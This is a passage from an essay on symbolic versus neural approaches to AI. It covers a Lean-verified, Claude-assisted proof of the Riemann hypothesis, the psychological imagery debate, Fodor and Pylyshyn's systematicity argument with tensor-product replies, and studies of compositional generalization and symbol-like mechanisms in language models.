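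Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda's run at MIT took less than half an hour.

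On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. All six checkers that Rubinstein's team ran on it accepted it.

As with Cyc's rules, people can read any single line of the proof, but nobody has understood the whole. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still leaves thirteen hypotheses for the Lean code to supply. Alpöge's version in ordinary mathematical prose is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one does not. When a proof is this long, the advantage of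 writing it in a formal language is that a machine can check it.

### Who did the hard part?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He gives much of the credit to Lean, which he describes as symbolic AI, and to Mathlib, which people built over many years. He also stresses Alpöge's guidance and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone.

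Marcus had made a similar argument the year before in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, after models did better with tools such as Python. A commenter in an online discussion of that essay thought it "looks like a surrender". If a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neuro-symbolic, the commenter wrote, the big AI companies have been winning for Marcus's side since 2022. On the connectionist reading, the network learned Python and Lean much as it learned French, and then did the difficult part, finding the proof.

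One way to judge how much each component contributes is to remove it. Without a network, Lean can check a proof but can hardly find a deep one, and in its first decade nobody expected it to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Networks do rather well without Lean. Their gold-medal proofs at the 2025 Olympiad were in ordinary language. More than half of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came without Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of these because of a sign error. Human guidance also matters less than Marcus suggests. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months but most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

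The proof's discovery by a neural network supports the connectionists, but Marcus better explains why people believe the proof. Few mathematicians would have accepted 17 million lines from a network without a formal check. Lean's results can also be used to train networks, as they were for AlphaProof, so some of a network's skill at proofs may come from the checker.

In 2022 Marcus wrote that "the whole game" was to discover the right way to build hybrids, and he listed several elaborate candidates. Plain text was the connection that worked for Lean and Python. A language model reads and writes both as tokens, as it does English, so the same input format covers English and formal languages.

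### Where there is no checker

Lean could easily check the inference that Ann takes in lead from cup 17, but it could not check that the photograph shows Ann. We have to ask a person or another network about that, and either may be wrong. A program can check whether a harmony exercise avoids parallel fifths, but not whether the tune is any good. A reasoner working with everyday knowledge can show that a conclusion follows from "cups are fragile", but it cannot discover that steel cups are an exception.

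Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

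Marcus expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to be of little use in biology, business or robotics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects them to work for anything "you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). These forecasts are partly compatible, because much of business and biology is hard to test quickly. But Yudkowsky's category extends beyond formal logic to things like a computer program's speed or a robot's success at stacking blocks, which are easy to measure without proving anything.

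The lack of a checker is not an argument for purely neural systems, because reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, also needs a way to score answers. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm.

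## Does the human mind store pictures and sentences in one format?

Both camps in AI have appealed to human thought. Newell and Simon expected people to turn out to be symbol systems, while Minsky thought that hearing a sentence calls up a picture as well as a script. From the 1970s, psychologists ran experiments to find out whether the mind holds anything like a picture. This "imagery debate" was about the data structure behind the experience of seeing things in the mind's eye, and nobody denied that people have that experience.

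### Descriptions, pictures or both

Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1973 that even when we seem to see a picture, the mind stores a description made of propositions rather than English sentences. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, explains that a proposition is true or false, follows explicit rules of formation and is more abstract than any sentence. "The cup is on the table" and its French translation would ideally share one proposition. Pylyshyn pointed out that when we hear the phrase "my living room", we recall the right memory without searching through stored pictures. When we forget part of a scene, we also tend to lose something meaningful, such as a lamp, rather than an arbitrary piece, like the corner torn off a photograph.

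Stephen Kosslyn held that some mental representations have the layout of a picture, which makes them analogical in Sloman's sense, like a map. The layout need not be physical, since a computer can treat an array as a grid no matter where in memory it stores the cells. A representation of a cup in this format must include a size and an orientation, which a description can leave out.

Allan Paivio proposed that the mind uses two linked codes, one for words and one for images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* describes how this explains the effect of imagery on memory. A word that evokes an image leaves a trace in both systems, so "cup" should be easier to remember than "truth". On Paivio's theory, the mind keeps the sight of a red cup and a sentence about it in different formats, while on Pylyshyn's it stores both in the same one.

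### Rotating shapes and scanning a map

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether the two shapes were the same apart from a rotation. In half the pairs, one shape was a mirror image of the other. The time people took to answer "same" rose linearly with the angle between the shapes, from about one second for no rotation to four or five seconds for 180 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page. People seemed to be turning a solid object in their heads at a fixed speed. If the mind stored the shapes as a list of propositions, there would be no obvious reason for a large turn to take longer than a small one.

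Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, looked for a similar effect of distance. Students memorized a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake, until they could draw every location to within 0.64 cm. They then closed their eyes, pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard a second word, they pressed one button if it named something on the map and another if it did not. The seven landmarks gave 21 different distances. Three groups of eleven students did this with different instructions:

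| Instruction | Correlation between distance and response time |
|---|---|
| Imagine a black speck flying straight to the second landmark | 0.97 |
| Zoom in until the first landmark fills the image, then "see" the second before answering | 0.89 |
| Answer as quickly as possible, with or without the image | 0.09 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the times lay exactly on a rising straight line. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance matters only when people consult the image. If the map were a list, with extra entries to mark off the distances, the third group should have slowed down with distance too. In another experiment, students pictured letters along a line, and a greater distance to a letter and more letters in between each slowed them down independently. A simple list of letters would explain only the effect of the number of letters.

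### Imitating what seeing is like

In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) compares these results to the output of a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after two long-short pairs. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e, except after c", so taking the box apart would not explain it. Similarly, people know that it takes longer to look across a larger distance on a real map. When asked to imagine doing so, they imitate the time it would take, without necessarily being aware of what they know. Imitating the timing is part of the task, so someone who imagined the Minute Waltz in ten seconds would have misunderstood what they were asked to do.

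Pylyshyn proposed testing whether new instructions could change an effect. They should be able to if the effect comes from what people know or how they understand the task, but not if it comes from the fixed machinery of the mind. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map with lights, on which one light came on as another went out. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The distance between the lights had no effect on their times. In a second experiment, people focused on one place, then gave the compass direction to it from another. This required them to use the map and take the viewpoint of the second place, but it did not draw attention to the journey between the two. Distance again had no effect.

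Kosslyn's theory can accommodate the result with the lights, since attention might jump across a mental picture as well as slide. The compass experiment is harder to accommodate, because if attention can jump whenever the task doesn't suggest travelling, the scanning times depend at least partly on the instructions.

Some scanning effects appear even when nobody tells people to form or scan an image. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people a few dots, removed them, and asked whether an arrow pointed to where one of the dots had been. Answers took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. Pylyshyn accepts that knowledge may not be the only cause, and suggests that attention or memory could contribute. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found that the rates at which people scan mental images are highly correlated with the rates at which they scan things they can see. Using the same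 process for both would explain this, though a good imitation of seeing might also produce matching rates.

Pylyshyn explains mental rotation by limits on working memory rather than by imitation. He thinks these limits make people compare the shapes piece by piece over small angles, whatever format the shapes are in. Recordings of eye movements support him, because they show people looking back and forth between corresponding features. In his own experiments, the apparent speed of rotation also depended on how hard a comparison people had to make afterwards, whereas a rigid picture should turn at the same speed regardless.

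The best evidence against inner pictures is people's failure to find new things in their mental images. Reisberg and Chambers, in *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions*, report experiments in which mental images were completely unambiguous, unlike drawings such as the one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Peter Slezak asked people to memorize simple figures that look like something else after a quarter turn. Nobody could recognize the second object by turning the figure mentally, but they could all draw the original from memory, turn the paper and see the second object at once. However, Mary Peterson found that 30% to 65% of people could reinterpret parts of some images, though hints helped them a great deal and the new interpretations often differed from those people reach by looking.

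### Pictures in the visual cortex

Brain imaging seemed to offer a more direct test. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, so activity there forms a distorted map of what the eye sees. In 1995 Kosslyn and others measured blood flow while people imagined objects at different sizes. Activity was greater towards the back of this region for small images and towards the front for large ones, as it is when people see small and large objects.

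Pylyshyn objects that the larger images activated a different area of the cortex, not a larger one. A change of location does not explain longer scanning times, as a longer path across the cortex might. The cortical map is also flat, yet people scan and rotate images in depth as easily as in two dimensions. Some people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex still have mental images, and people blind from birth show much the same rotation and scanning effects as sighted people. These tasks may therefore depend on a general sense of space rather than on vision.

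Pylyshyn's answer to one of Martha Farah's cases is less satisfying. After surgery on her visual cortex, a patient's field of view narrowed, and so did her mental images. He replies that she had had almost a year to learn how the world now looked to her, and could imitate that. He may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any match between imagery and vision, so it is very hard to refute.

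Kosslyn (2003) answered that activity in the lower-level visual areas is well documented. In 1999 his team also used magnetic pulses to disrupt the primary visual cortex, which slowed people down both when they compared striped patterns from memory and when they looked at them. This suggests that the region contributes to mental imagery. Later results are mixed. In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of 46 imaging studies and found no consistent activity in the early visual areas during imagery, but they did find it in the left fusiform gyrus, a higher visual area that helps people recognize objects.

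### Why response times cannot settle it

Anderson argued in 1978 that experiments on behaviour alone could never show whether the mind stores pictures or propositions, because a change in the data structure can be offset by a change in the operations that act on it.

Suppose that the mind encodes a stimulus S as an image I = E(S), that an operation T transforms the image, and that D turns the result into a response. Let f translate each image into a description, with no two images sharing a description, so that f⁻¹ can translate back. A rival theory can then use descriptions throughout:

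E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

If J is the description of image I, then T\*(J) is the description of T(I). The second mind passes through a matching state at every step and gives the same response. It also takes the same time if it can translate and transform quickly enough.

Zhang and colleagues used this same indirect method to match a step of network training with an operation on a logical theory, and the same objection applies to both. A mind that keeps turning its descriptions back into pictures isn't a convincing alternative to one that uses pictures. Anderson replies that a more direct operation usually exists, and gives the example of deciding whether a tilted letter is an R or a mirror-image R.

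Suppose that the letter is tilted 60 degrees clockwise. On the picture theory, the mind stores a grid of filled and empty squares and turns it upright in steps of, say, 10 degrees. Each step moves every filled square:

(x, y) → (x cos 10° − y sin 10°, x sin 10° + y cos 10°)

On the description theory, the mind describes a tilted R by recording its lines, their lengths, how they join and the tilt of the whole letter. If the tilt is 60 degrees, the mind reduces it by 10 degrees at a time until it reaches 0, then compares the result with a stored R. A mind that turned a picture of the letter 10 degrees at a time would also take six steps before making that comparison. Anderson argued that it is no more arbitrary to suppose that the mind changes an angle slowly than that it turns a picture slowly. He concluded that only decisive physiological evidence could identify the format, although considerations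 such as simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice.

Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. One objection is that a propositional theory does not deserve equal credit just because someone can adjust it to fit data that favoured images. This rule is reasonable, but so is Anderson's reply that a successful prediction supports a data structure and its operations together. For example, the picture theory predicts slow rotation only if we add the assumption that images turn slowly.

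Herbert Simon tried to make the question testable by defining a mental image by the operations it makes fast, so that psychologists could identify one by timing people. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, finds in Simon's 1970s work on mental imagery the origin of the distinction between informational and computational equivalence, which Larkin and Simon later applied to pulleys. One of Simon's examples was a rectangle ABCD, twice as long as it is high, with a line joining the midpoints of its long sides. It is laborious to work out from sentences and the axioms of geometry whether this line crosses the diagonal AC, but in a diagram we can see that it does.

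Waszek illustrates the idea with a university that stores its student files by number. If the archivists add an index of names, the staff upstairs can get any file by name as quickly as if the files were shelved alphabetically. Simon defines a representation by which requests are fast, not by how the files are arranged. By that standard, Anderson's two minds have the same representation of the letter R, as far as this task can show. Waszek considers the approach plausible for psychology, where it is now widespread, but it doesn't answer Kosslyn's original question about the layout. AI engineers are in a better position, since they can read and alter every number in a network.

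### People who see no mental images

Perhaps one person in a hundred reports having no visual imagery, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. Most people with aphantasia can still do the classic imagery tasks. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found in 2024 that this group was slower but more accurate at mental rotation than other people. In a study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, 61 people with aphantasia and 52 without it drew photographs of rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects, used less colour and relied more on written labels, but they placed the objects just as accurately.

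These results fit the idea that the mind stores the appearance of objects separately from their positions. They also show that people can do an "imagery" task without experiencing an image, as one would expect from Anderson's argument. But people who experience no image may still store information in a picture-like format. In 2025 Pearson, Ming Meng and colleagues could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, although this activity did not resemble the activity when the same people looked at the pattern.

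### A language of thought among other formats

Pylyshyn's side of the debate has revived in a more modest form. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the hypothesis that much of thought takes place in a "language of thought", an idea that Jerry Fodor developed in 1975. They list six properties that tend to occur together in such a language:

- It has separate parts. We can delete "square" from "pink square" and keep "pink", but in a picture of a pink square the same region shows both.
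- Parts keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to things, which gives something true or false.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- The mind can use its expressions for inference automatically, without help from English or any other spoken language.
- Its symbols can be abstract, so that one can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

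Much of their evidence comes from vision, animals and infants, where spoken language is least likely to be responsible. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed one-year-olds two toys with identical tops, such as a dinosaur and a flower. A screen hid both toys, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible. When the dinosaur appeared from behind the screen, the flower had to be in the cup. Infants looked longer if the cup turned out to contain a dinosaur. They had apparently ruled out that possibility, but it is harder to show that they used mental symbols for "or" and "not" to do so.

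Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow for other formats in the mind besides the language-like one. They think at least some of the representations behind rotation and scanning are picture-like, and they also allow for mental maps, vectors and structures like those in deep neural networks. Their view is closer to Minsky's pluralism than to Pylyshyn's position in 1973, and it gives little support to the argument that AI should have a single format because people do. In a published reply, Hartshorne and colleagues agree that language-like representations are part of the best explanation, but argue that nobody can understand them independently of the mind's other components. In *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, their response to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) expect the empirical questions to take a decade or more to answer.

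## Can neural networks represent and recombine structure?

According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, one mark of a language of thought is that its parts keep their identity when they change roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this property central to their case against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that a network either can't explain how people recombine the parts of a thought, or can explain it only by implementing a symbol system.

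### The argument from systematicity

Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain this. If both thoughts consist of the same three parts, a mind that can assemble one can assemble the other.
3. A network either has representations with such parts, and processes that respond to them, or it does not.
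4. A network without them leaves systematicity unexplained.
5. A network with them is a symbol system made of units and connections, so connectionism describes only how a brain or a computer implements the symbols.

If the argument works, connectionism is either a failed theory of thought or no rival to the symbolic one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate how odd an unsystematic mind would be by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. They suspect that animals don't either, since it would be strange if you could teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. The argument from systematicity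 needs only a few short sentences that everyone understands, whereas an older argument for structured symbols relies on the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could reject.

They base their view that networks lack the right kind of parts on a simple inference, from "A and B" to "A". A symbolic machine can have a rule that writes P whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q". The expression "A and B" physically contains "A", and the same rule works for any two statements, however long. In a simple network, one node stands for "A and B" and excites another node that stands for "A". Our label for the first node contains an "A", but the node itself does not, and the network would run the same way with different labels or none. It would need another connection to get from "C and D" to "C".

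Spreading each node over many units does not help, because the parts of the resulting pattern need not represent anything. Hinton suggested features that combine a person with a role, such as John-as-lover. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this feature is no more related to John-as-loved than to "has a handle", so nothing explains why a mind that has John-as-lover should also have John-as-loved.

### Early replies

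Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that psychologists could study thought without knowing how the brain implements it, just as we can understand a Prolog program without knowing what hardware it runs on. But the hardware affects how fast a program runs and what happens when something breaks. Connectionists had estimated that any brain process lasting less than a second has time for only about 100 consecutive steps. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in that time, so they can't be doing it by moving 1 from one number to the other a million times. If a network has similar patterns for "peach" and "apricot", damage that stops it from producing one word will tend to make it produce the other, whereas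 a damaged conventional memory is no more likely to produce a related word than an unrelated one.

This is a good defence of studying networks, but it still relies on symbols to explain systematicity. David Chalmers went further, arguing that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning would rule out structured representations in any network, even though they agree that a network can have them by implementing a symbol system. He also looked for structured processing that was not an implementation of symbols. In a 1990 experiment, he trained one network to compress sentences into vectors and another to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive form. The second network also worked on sentences outside its training set, and it never had to take a sentence apart before rearranging the words, as a symbolic program would.

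Chalmers's network had learned its own way to encode a sentence as a vector, and it was hard to tell how the encoding worked. Paul Smolensky developed a general encoding method that people can follow by hand.

### Multiplying names by roles

Represent two people and two roles by these vectors:

- John = (1, 2)
- Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (1, 0)
- loved = (0, 1)

Adding the two names gives (4, 3), whoever loves whom. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, avoids this by multiplying each name by its role before adding. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. We can lay these products out as a matrix, with one row for each entry of the name:

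John ⊗ lover = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

Mary ⊗ loved = [[0, 3], [0, 1]]

The sum of the two matrices represents "John loves Mary". Exchanging the roles gives "Mary loves John":

John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

Mary ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved = [[3, 1], [1, 2]]

The two sentences now have different representations, and a network can recover who does what. Multiplying the first matrix by "lover" gives (1 × 1 + 3 × 0, 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying it by "loved" gives Mary.

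Both matrices use the same vector for John, so a network that can build one can build the other by the same multiplication. Hinton's separate features for John-as-lover and John-as-loved lacked this connection. The method also preserves similarity, since replacing John with someone who has a similar vector changes the matrix only slightly.

Each name has its own column in this example, as in a database row, only because of the role vectors chosen. If "loved" is (0.6, 0.8) instead, "John loves Mary" becomes [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]], and the first column mixes John with Mary. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −0.75) still returns exactly (1, 2), the vector for John, because (1, −0.75) gives 1 when multiplied by "lover" and 0 when multiplied by "loved". Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than the role vectors have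 dimensions, the answers become mixtures, though Smolensky shows that they get worse gradually.

### What nesting costs

Thoughts can contain other thoughts, as in "Ann thinks that John loves Mary". We can represent this by treating the whole matrix for "John loves Mary" as a name and multiplying it by the role "what Ann thinks". The matrix's four numbers become eight. In general, if a name has n numbers and a role has m, a structure nested d levels deep needs n × mᵈ numbers. If a name has 100 numbers and a role has 10, the structure needs 1,000 numbers at one level, 10,000 at two and 10 million at five.

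Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by keeping every vector the same length. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1991) combine a name a with a role b by circular convolution:

cₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ bₖ₋ⱼ

The subscripts wrap around. This sums the tensor's n² products in n groups, so the result is the same length as the input vectors. Structures can then be nested without making the vectors longer, but the summing loses information.

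Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme (1998) is the simplest illustration of how much they lose. Each name and each role is a random list of n numbers, all +1 or −1. The scheme joins a name to a role by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and it represents k pairs by adding up their products. If John is the lover, multiplying the sum by the list for "lover" turns his product back into the list for John, since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. The other products become noise. Multiplying the result by the list for John and adding up the entries gives about n. Doing the same with an unrelated name gives about 0, give or take √(kn).

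For five pairs and lists of 1,000 numbers, John therefore scores about 1,000, while a wrong name typically scores within about 70 of zero. For 100 pairs, that range grows to about 316 on either side of zero. If there are 1,000 names to choose from, the highest-scoring wrong name will then outscore John roughly half the time. To store four times as many pairs equally reliably, we need lists about four times as long.

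These schemes differ less than they seem to. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), every major vector symbolic architecture is equivalent to a tensor product followed by a linear transformation.

### Is systematicity guaranteed?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that tensor products only look like structured symbols. The sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but the matrix [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]] does not contain John's vector, (1, 2), which appears only if somebody extracts it. They argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so the parts of a tensor product can't explain what a network does.

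They also objected that nothing forces a network to be systematic. An engineer can wire a network to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but can just as easily wire one to represent only the first. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* quotes them as saying that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between the two.

Smolensky answered, most fully in 1995, that parts can explain a system's behaviour without being separate causes of it. The activations and weights are the only causes, but the overall pattern is the sum of its parts, so we can calculate what each part contributes to the result. An architecture that represents everything as tensor products, and processes them with matching operations, will be systematic. This gives Fodor and McLaughlin their guarantee, but only because the designer has ruled out all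 other networks.

Ken Aizawa showed that symbolic systems have the same difficulty. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example of a Turing machine with the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Someone could program it to write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Structured symbols make systematic thought possible, but a suitable program still has to use them. A neural network gets its "program" from training, so researchers have to test whether it recombines familiar parts.

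### SCAN and its successors

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed the best-known test, SCAN, in 2018. A network learns to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random between training and testing, the networks got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on the command "jump" by itself and on every kind of command with the other verbs. When they tested these networks on combinations such as "jump twice", the best one got 1.2% right. People who learn a new verb easily understand it in such combinations. In another test, on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best network got 20.8% right.

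Accuracy was about 90% when the held-out command was "turn left" instead of "jump". Turning left occurs in many other SCAN commands, so the training data already included that action in varied contexts.

In COGS, a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a model must give the meanings of English sentences. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training but 16–35% on new kinds of sentences. For example, a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

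In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a much better result by training a transformer on thousands of small invented languages, one after another, so that it would learn to work out rules from examples. In one such language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. On a new language, the network got about 82% of the answers right and people got about 81%. With the same kind of training, networks got less than 1% of SCAN's "jump" test wrong, but they still failed completely on longer outputs.

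Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, disagree, because they found that the network struggles with rules that differ even slightly from those in its training. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the transformer, along with an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time), and tested both more closely:

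| Test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Rules that place a function word between two phrases | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Inputs of two words | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Inputs of eight words | 64.5% | 10.5% |

The benchmark was fairly easy. Of its 200 languages, 178 used a set of rule forms that the networks had already practised together, and only one contained a rule form new to them. On nine-word inputs, one word longer than any in training, the transformer's accuracy fell to 16.3%. A larger network would probably not fix this, since doubling the transformer's width from 128 to 256 raised its benchmark score by only about two points.

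A network's failure on long inputs is, by itself, weak evidence that it can't represent structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people who can't follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" know the rules but run out of memory, and the same allowance should be made for a network. But Willkomm and colleagues also found that the transformer could apply each of two rules correctly and still fail when it had to apply one to the result of the other. This failure is much closer to understanding "John loves Mary" without understanding "Mary loves John".

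### Does scale bring recombination?

The networks in these tests are tiny by current standards, and they learned only from sentences that programs generated from simple grammars. Large language models do far better. Models that write formal proofs millions of lines long must combine familiar definitions and steps in ways that nobody had written down. But large models differ from small ones in several ways at once, and controlled experiments suggest that the variety of the training data matters more than its quantity or the size of the network.

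*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) kept the training set at 100,000 SCAN examples but varied the share of distinct commands from 4% to 80%. Networks trained on fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports a larger effect. On the hardest part of COGS, where whole sentence structures are new, transformers' scores rose from about 2% to above 90% when the training set contained more kinds of the relevant structure.

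The training method also makes some difference. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), models trained with rewards for correct answers did better on SCAN's length test than models trained to imitate examples, but both got worse as the outputs got longer.

Vision networks show the same pattern. Suppose a network trained on red cubes and blue spheres has to recognize a blue cube. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy dropped by 27–95% on such unseen combinations. Training on a wider range of combinations solved the problem, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not.

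Image generators have to solve the reverse problem of attaching each property in a description to the right object. If you ask for a red cube and a blue sphere, a weak generator may draw a blue cube and a red sphere, which is the visual equivalent of confusing John with Mary. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) still called this a long-standing challenge in October 2026. *SANEval* (2026) scored several generators from 0 to 1 on whether objects had the colours and shapes that the prompt gave them:

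| Generator | Colour, one object | Colour, more than ten | Shape, one object | Shape, more than ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

A generator can't mix up objects when the prompt has only one, so the low scores in those columns must have other causes, such as odd shapes that the generators can't draw. The drop from one object to more than ten is more informative, though crowded pictures are harder in other ways too. Imagen 4.0 Ultra's colour score fell much less than its predecessor's. All three generators date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

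### Symbol-like mechanisms inside trained models

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, so test scores alone can't settle it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from structured representations. A network might give systematic answers without having structured representations, or the reverse, so researchers also have to examine the network's internals.

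*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model Llama3-70B on the kind of pattern Marcus had used with infants. The model saw two complete examples of a pattern such as ABA, made from random words, and the first two words of a third. It supplied the right last word 95% of the time. Since the words were random, it could not have relied on which words usually go together.

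Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that do the work in turn:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. Heads in the middle layers look at these marks and predict that the missing word will be an A, say.
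3. Heads in the later layers find the word that is playing the part of A in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

This is how a programmer would use a variable. To check that the marks mattered, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. When they copied the output of the relevant heads from one run into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other pattern. Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while switching off the less important heads did so only when nearly all of them were off. The marks also carried some information about the particular word, so they were not perfectly abstract.

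In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on the same task and measured how often changing only a network's internal mark for A or B switched its answer to the other pattern. A high rate means the network relies on the mark.

With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 words, the rate was 5%, although the networks solved the task. With ten patterns it was 95%, and with 500 or more words it was close to 100%. In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to the role of A and others to the role of B, so that a network could succeed by memorizing each word's role. When every word was restricted, the networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but the rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. Networks with a small vocabulary also failed when the words swapped roles.

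The design of the network hardly mattered. Plain networks without attention reached a rate of 100%, though they took about twice as long to learn the task. Like Llama3-70B, the small transformers had heads that marked words as A or B, but they used a different method to apply the pattern to the new words.

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, looked for tensor products in seven language models. They studied one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic puzzles, Python code and three kinds of grammar exercise. For each task they chose a set of roles, such as "adjective describing the object". They then fitted word vectors, role vectors and a linear transformation so that the tensor-product formula matched the model's vectors as closely as possible. When they replaced the model's vectors for the input with the formula's vectors in every layer, the model's accuracy fell by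 less than 2.4 percentage points on every task. A formula that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse.

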